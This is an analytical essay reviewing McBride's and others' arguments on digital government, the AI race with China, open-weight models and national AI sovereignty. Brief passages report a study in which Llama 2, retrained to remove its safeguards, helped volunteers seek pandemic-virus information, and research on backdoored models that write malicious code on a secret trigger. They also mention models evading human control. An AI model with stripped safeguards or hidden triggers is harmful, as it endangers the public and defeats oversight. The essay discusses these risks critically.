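Raieste and colleagues argue that democracy is the most efficient system of government and that a digital state built on democratic principles will share this advantage. They cite studies in which democracies have better health, more education, less poverty, stronger science and faster growth. They concede that an authoritarian state may perform a particular function better.

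Most of this evidence comes from comparisons between countries, which do not establish causation. Wealth and education may make a country more likely to become and remain democratic, or older institutions may have produced both prosperity and democracy. Some of the cited work addresses this problem more directly, including "Democracy Does Cause Growth", by Acemoglu and co-authors, and Kudamatsu's study, which used survey data to test whether democratisation reduced infant mortality in sub-Saharan Africa. These studies strengthen the causal case for growth and infant health, but not for all the outcomes taken together, which the claim requires.

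The argument from politics to software is weaker still. Even if elections and free debate make a country richer, federated databases might not make its government more efficient. Raieste and colleagues reason that principles that have worked for societies should also work for information systems. They cite Conway's law, the observation that organisations design systems that resemble the way they communicate. That could explain why a centralised state builds centralised software, but it does not show that such software performs worse. Security and limits on power are narrower but better grounds for keeping registers separate, and Estonia's experience offers some support for them.

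### The essay on bureaucracy

*Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (McBride, 2025) moves from how one government should work to which governments will gain most from AI. Most discussion of this competition concerns chips, energy, talent and money. McBride argues that administrative ability matters too. Large projects, such as doubling a country's power generation, need officials who can plan and carry them out, and officials also have to manage an economy that AI disrupts. He expects governments that reorganise their work around AI to make faster and better decisions, including in defence, and then to be able to export their systems and standards to other states.

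He supports this with history, arguing that bureaucracies have lasted since the Qin dynasty because they work, and that countries that invested early in digital government went on to influence others. Longevity is weaker evidence than he suggests, since an institution can also survive because nobody is able to replace it. The second argument fits the spread of Estonia's X-Road software, but the Faroe Islands needed new legislation and years of work after adopting it.

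In McBride's comparison, none of the four main players has every strength. The United States has the leading AI companies, the capital and the computing power, but no clear vision of an AI-enabled bureaucracy, and its federal structure and public distrust of government make one harder to form. China has the second most competitive AI industry, an "incredibly effective" digital government and experience exporting smart-city technology, but American export controls restrict its access to chips. The EU depends on American technology but has strong digital governments, shared systems for identity and data exchange, and rules that other countries copy. India has no leading AI model of its own, but it has a large technical workforce and the India Stack, a set of open digital building blocks that many developing countries have adopted in some form.

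He then sketches three futures:

- The EU becomes a digital power, the United States modernises its bureaucracy, and the two export a shared system that limits China's influence.
- The United States withdraws and keeps its best models closed. Europe and India, possibly with China, offer the world open-source AI for government that is less advanced but widely available.
- The United States withdraws or fails to invest, Europe falls short, and China builds the infrastructure for most of the world's digital governments.

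The comparison describes conditions in 2025, mostly without figures. The scenarios are predictions, and McBride gives no probabilities for them. His statement that AI's transformation of bureaucracy is "inevitable" is also a prediction. He expects the Chinese-led future to be more authoritarian but also "highly effective and efficient". This is hard to reconcile with the white paper he co-wrote the same year, in which a digital dictatorship has low efficiency overall. He also writes that China's digital government has high public support, so by his account it does well on trust, one of the white paper's three outcomes.

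Evidence from 2026 supports McBride on the spread of AI through government more than on who benefits. Estonia's public institutions have carried out more than 130 AI projects, from transcription in courts to environmental monitoring, according to the OECD's *Next phase of Estonia's digital transformation* (2026). Meanwhile, the country's labour productivity fell from about 89% of the EU average in 2021 to 79% in 2025. Estonia shows that a country can have one of the world's most capable digital governments and still lose ground economically. This does not refute McBride, because government software can affect productivity across the whole economy only slightly.

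The OECD nevertheless considers Estonia well placed to use AI because of its digital foundations. McBride argues the same, and both claims are still forecasts. Testing them would require comparing countries with similar access to AI but different administrative ability, using measures such as processing times, error rates and staff hours before and after adoption.

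## AI regulation, open models and national sovereignty, 2022 to 2026

McBride first wrote about AI policy as a question of law, whereas his essay on bureaucracy treats AI as a contest between states. In the chapter *Transnational Digital Governance and Its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*, Dempsey, McBride and colleagues (2022) call the European Union's approach arguably the most successful attempt to regulate AI so far. They argue that EU rules work inside Europe and shape conduct elsewhere through the "Brussels effect", in which companies that want to sell in Europe's large market follow its rules everywhere and other governments copy them. The EU's AI Act was then still a proposal, so they could not judge how it worked in practice.

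One co-author, Joanna Bryson, continued this line of argument. Her *Human Experience and AI Regulation* (2024), written as the Act neared adoption, explained how EU law works towards human-centred AI. McBride turned to what he thought regulation could not achieve.

### What he wanted besides regulation

McBride (2023) argued in *AI, Geopolitics, Regulation, and Digital Innovation* that AI was already regulated, because laws against discrimination, intellectual property theft and causing someone's death apply whether or not software is involved. He wanted existing regulators to gain new skills and powers, praised the British government for planning this, and opposed new agencies for AI, including an international one modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog.

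His approach suits AI with a particular use, such as a diagnostic tool that a medical regulator can assess. It suits general models less well, because they are used in many fields at once and no sector's regulator is responsible for testing them before release. According to an article in Lawfare, the most advanced models are likely enough to develop dangerous abilities, such as helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction or evading human control, to justify regulation targeted at them.

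In *Regulation is Not Enough*, also published in 2023, in Just Security, McBride urged democracies to concentrate on winning "the race for AI supremacy". He wanted them to build the best systems, own the data centres and undersea cables that AI runs on, bring private companies into their foreign policy, and limit access to the most advanced AI. He argued that authoritarian governments had an advantage because they could collect personal and biometric data in ways that democracies never could.

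*Regulate or Compete?*, a forum essay on American policy, replies that people overestimate this autocratic advantage and that the United States' lead is large enough to allow for guardrails. In his article, McBride cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on "weaponized interdependence", in which a state uses its hold over a network to cut others off, and he notes that private firms now run much of the network. He advises governments to support those firms, but doesn't say what should stop the firms from using this power for their own ends.

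### The case for open-weight models

By June 2024 McBride had changed his mind about limiting access, at least for models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. McBride usually calls such models open source, although that term strictly requires more than published weights. In *Open Source AI*, published in Just Security, he pointed out that much of the digital world runs on free software such as Linux and predicted the same for AI. Whoever supplied the most popular open models would then influence the infrastructure built on them.

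He thought Western policy had helped China become that supplier. American controls on chips and bans on companies such as Huawei had pushed Chinese firms towards open technology, which no foreign government could take away from them. He wanted Western governments to buy, fund and cooperate internationally on open models. Otherwise, he warned, critical infrastructure around the world would depend on Chinese models that carried authoritarian values.

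In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model about as good as OpenAI's o1. McBride said on Just Security's podcast the following month that American policymakers should worry less about the model itself than about how quickly academics and whole countries took it up. He supported export controls on chips but criticised how Washington had explained them. The outgoing Biden administration had just sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips and put several NATO allies in the second. McBride said Eastern Europeans had told him that they should therefore look to open models, and that China had the best ones.

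McBride and Adam Thierer developed this into a programme in the R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025). They argued that Washington had relied on controls while China gave its models away. They wanted the United States to explain its export rules better, promote American open models abroad and use AI across its economy and government. Apart from the popularity of Chinese models, they offered little evidence that countries were turning towards Beijing.

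Later figures support their claim about popularity. According to War on the Rocks, Alibaba's Qwen models have passed 700 million downloads, more than any other family of open models. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, performs within a percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. McBride's forecast on the podcast, that strict export controls would make Chinese firms struggle to bring their models to the world, was less accurate. A shortage of chips in China does little to stop a university in India from running a downloaded model on its own computers.

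Downloads may not bring lasting influence. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, another guest on the podcast, doubted that models are "sticky". He said many users would quickly switch if Meta released a better model tomorrow. He worried more about data centres, power supplies and 5G networks, which are expensive to replace and tend to bring the supplier's other products with them.

The argument about values has a similar weakness. Heim noted that DeepSeek's censorship happens mostly in the company's own service rather than in the model. Someone who downloads the weights avoids the service's censorship and can retrain the model to remove more.

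### The case against, and McBride's reply

Retraining can also remove safeguards. Anjali Gopal and colleagues (2023), in *Will Releasing the Weights of Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?*, asked volunteers to use two versions of Meta's Llama 2 to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused openly malicious requests. A version retrained to drop its safeguards gave some volunteers nearly all the key information. The study shows that a developer's safeguards matter little once other people have the weights, but it had no group working with only a search engine, so it does not show how much the model added.

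A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model or close accounts, but it cannot recall published weights that people have already copied. Gopal and colleagues conclude that publishing the weights of future models will spread dangerous abilities, however carefully developers train the models to refuse harmful requests.

McBride presents much of the case against open models fairly in *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (Just Security, 2024). He accepts that attackers can strip out safety features, that developers cannot monitor what people do with a downloaded model, and that openness involves a trade-off. He wrote the article after a report that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model. Some in Congress wanted to pass the ENFORCE Act, which McBride says could have stopped American companies from releasing model weights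 at all.

He replies that the army researchers had used an early Llama model, which was already obsolete, and that China had better models of its own. He adds that rivals can also copy capabilities from closed models by training new models on their answers, a technique called distillation. Finally, he argues that if America stopped publishing models, the rest of the world would use Chinese ones.

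This is a good answer to the fear that open weights give American technology to China. It doesn't answer Gopal and colleagues, who worry about a small group with no model of its own. Whether withholding a model reduces that danger depends on what other developers have already published. Withholding an American model doesn't help if an equally capable Chinese one is available. But publishing a model well ahead of every open one gives everyone abilities they didn't have before, and can't be reversed. McBride does not say at what level of ability, if any, a company should keep its weights private.

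American opinion has nevertheless moved towards McBride's position. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode with McBride, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2025) describe a swift shift from fear of open models to support for them. In August 2026 Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter calling on the United States to lead in open-weight AI. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, made much the same argument in *Why open source AI became an American national priority*. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome.

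### How much the race explains

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies have promoted the idea of a race with China because it serves their interests. It describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which the head of Scale AI told President Trump that America must win "the AI War". The rivalry may still be real, but the companies' motives are a reason to check whether a particular rule would change which country leads.

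Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds that safety rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would help or harm the United States. This answers general complaints about regulation better than it answers McBride's point about weights, because a ban on publishing weights would take American companies out of the open-weight market altogether, while required safety tests would add a cost to each model.

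The choice McBride presents between an American and a Chinese future also leaves out what many governments say they want. Bennett School (2026) analysed 327 official policy documents from four international groupings, including the African Union and the G20, and concluded that most of the countries involved reject the choice and design their AI policies around their own problems, such as farming and informal work. The documents date from 2015 to 2024 and record intentions, and a government that refuses to take sides on paper may still have only American or Chinese suppliers.

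### Sovereignty as choice

McBride and four colleagues wrote the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) for governments in that position. By their figures, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15%, and the rest of the world about 10%, mostly in Europe. Only 32 countries have data centres built for AI, so around 160 depend on foreign ones. The capacity shares are based on where the machines are located, and American companies also own data centres abroad, so the figures probably understate American control.

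McBride and his co-authors conclude that most states cannot be self-sufficient in AI and should stop trying. They define AI sovereignty as agency and choice, a state's ability to decide deliberately how it uses and governs AI while depending on others for parts of it. In their account, a government has to balance three aims that it cannot all maximise at once:

- control, through investment in domestic capability
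- access to the most advanced AI, through global suppliers
- coherence between its regulation, industrial policy, spending and diplomacy

They call this a trilemma, but the report does not show that any two of the aims rule out the third, as a strict trilemma requires. A rich state could increase both its control and its access by spending more, and neither aim inherently makes policy incoherent. The three aims are better understood as competing for the same money and political attention.

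At each layer of the AI stack, from energy and chips up to applications, a government can *control* a system through ownership or legal authority, *steer* it through purchasing, standards and regulation, or *depend* on a foreign supplier. In the paper's terms, a dependent government is either a "maker", which negotiates joint development or a transfer of technology, or a "taker", which adopts a system whole and can barely modify, audit or govern it.

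The report then recommends seven levers:

1. Secure access to frontier models and computing power, with multi-year contracts that guarantee capacity and forbid interruptions.
2. Spread AI through the economy and public services, where most of its value will come from.
3. Pool and publish national demand, so that suppliers and investors take a small market seriously.
4. Require interoperability, so that agencies can change suppliers without rebuilding their systems.
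5. Adapt smaller and open-weight models to national languages and needs.
6. Invest in skills, including officials who can test and buy AI.
7. Plan data centres and electricity supply together.

The fourth lever is closest to McBride's earlier research. The white paper on efficiency had already described the freedom to leave a supplier as part of digital sovereignty.

Defining sovereignty as choice is weak because almost any arrangement can qualify. Even a government that buys everything from one foreign company can say that it chose to. The report warns about "sovereignty as a service", in which technology firms sell local clouds that look independent but deepen dependence. Yet it lists Bleu, an Orange and Capgemini venture that offers Microsoft's cloud services, among the initiatives that reinforce France's control. Bleu may still protect French data from foreign courts, but it would be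 less useful if Microsoft stopped supplying the software.

Most of the evidence in the six country studies is about plans and promised investment. Kenya, for example, is supposed to show that states with few resources can attain sovereignty, and the main evidence is a $1 billion commitment by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 to a geothermal-powered data centre. A better test would be how long a country's hospitals could keep working if a supplier withdrew, and how much it would cost to replace that supplier.

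### One country, layer by layer

A hypothetical country of ten million people has spare hydropower, its own language and good public registers, but no chip industry. If it followed the report, it might make these choices.

| Layer | Choice | Posture |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Own a small data centre for critical services and rent the rest abroad | Control and depend |
| Energy | Offer hydropower to data centres that reserve capacity for public services | Steer |
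| Data | Keep health records at home and publish a large collection of texts in the national language | Control |
| Models | Buy access to a frontier model and adapt an open-weight one as a fallback | Depend, with a reserve |
| Applications | Buy office software but build health and benefits tools with local firms | Depend and control |
| Skills | Train officials to test models and pay engineers enough to keep them | Control |
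| Governance | Set rules for high-risk uses and negotiate with suppliers jointly with its neighbours | Steer |

The data centre can be small because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. As an invented example, if hospitals sent the open-weight model 200,000 letters a day to summarise, and each letter occupied one AI chip for five seconds, the work would take a million chip-seconds a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so about 12 chips running around the clock would be enough. With three times that capacity for busy hours and a duplicate at a second site, the country would need about 70 chips. By comparison, the report estimates that the chips alone for Colossus 2, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI is building, will probably cost over $6 billion.

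Now suppose a foreign company offers its best model at a low price if the hospitals move their records to its cloud. If the government accepted, it would get better summaries but lose control of the records and contradict the country's data policy. It could instead keep patient letters on the open-weight model and use the foreign one for work that involves no personal data, but it would then have to pay for two systems and staff who understand both.

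The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a government that chooses its fallback on quality may end up with the models that McBride warned about in 2024. The report does not resolve this problem. Running the weights domestically keeps patient data away from the developer, but it does not rule out hidden behaviour. On the podcast, Heim described research in which a model wrote good code until a secret trigger made it write malicious code, and he said that such triggers are very hard to find. In an article for Just Security, he and Konstantin Pilz recommended restricting Chinese open models in critical American systems. A smaller country could do the same, but its fallback would be weaker.

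### Whether access will last

The advice to rely on access assumes that companies will keep selling their best models. They already turn some customers away. McBride noted in Just Security in 2024 that OpenAI and others had begun to block access from China, to make their models harder for Chinese firms to copy. DeepSeek at one point accepted new users only with a Chinese phone number, which Heim took as a sign that it was short of computing power. A company could go further and reserve a model for its own use if it thought the model was too dangerous to release or more profitable to use than to sell.

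If the leading companies did that, the report's first lever would be much less effective. A contract against interruptions protects a service the customer already has, but it would not normally oblige a company to sell a model it considers too dangerous to release. In his foreword, Tony Blair calls failure to access and apply the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. By that standard, a country could follow all seven recommendations and still lose sovereignty if a company in San Francisco decided to withhold its best model.

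Governments can also withhold access. By the report's own account, the United Arab Emirates obtained American computing power by accepting export controls and limits on working with China. McBride described such weaponised interdependence in 2023. *Digital Disintegration*, an academic article on the politics of AI, finds that states are forming "techno-blocs" that coordinate control over chips and other inputs and exclude outsiders. A small state can negotiate entry to such a bloc but has little say over the terms.

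Open weights offer some protection, because a supplier cannot switch off a copy that a government already holds. A speaker on the podcast Interconnects calls them "the insurance policy" for disputes with AI companies. Its host, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, replies that open models are hard to fund. A government's copy also becomes outdated, and no developer is obliged to release a newer version.

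### The case for building at home

Advocates of public AI infrastructure argue that it would give governments more bargaining power with technology companies. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good* points out that Google, Microsoft and Amazon control most of the cloud computing that large-scale AI depends on, and calls this a direct obstacle to the sovereignty of middle powers. A government that cannot run its hospitals without a company will hesitate to fine that company or enforce an unwelcome law against it. On this view, a public data centre may be worth the money even if it costs more than a rented one, because it makes the government's threat to leave a provider believable.

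Demos Helsinki's *A Framework for Democratic AI Governance* argues that democratic safeguards have to apply from the design of a system and the collection of its data, since many important decisions have already been made by the time a government buys the product. The EU lacks the infrastructure for this, so the framework proposes enforcing existing rules and starting to build public AI infrastructure between 2026 and 2028.

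Neither kind of infrastructure would give Europe a model that an American company refuses to release. Europe would have to train its own, and the Tony Blair Institute thinks most governments should not try. Guy Ward-Jackson, lead author of the paper announced in the institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026), says a national frontier model would probably fall behind within months. His paper recommends investing in open tools, data and standards instead. The announcement does not name McBride as an author.

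Critics also question the institute's independence. It has received large donations from Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud computing to governments. Shone (2026), in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, reports that the institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology both placed senior staff in the British department that makes AI policy. In one case, the Tony Blair Institute hired the civil servant leading the government's AI programme and seconded them straight back to the same job. Shearer and Davies warn more broadly that the British government's humility about AI could turn into deference to the largest technology companies.

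In the sovereignty report, McBride and his co-authors thank staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft for their advice. They recommend long access contracts and pooled public demand, which would benefit such companies. But they also want governments to require open interfaces, portable data and a legal right to switch, which would make it easier to leave a supplier. The conflict of interest is a reason to examine each recommendation separately.

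The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. McBride and his co-authors want domestic computing for critical services, and few advocates of public infrastructure want every country to make its own chips. They mainly disagree about how much to build, who should own it, and whether European countries should try to build frontier models together. The report's cost argument is convincing for Kenya or Estonia but weaker for the European Union as a whole. McBride said on the podcast that Europe had the computing power, talent and capital to have made a breakthrough like DeepSeek's.
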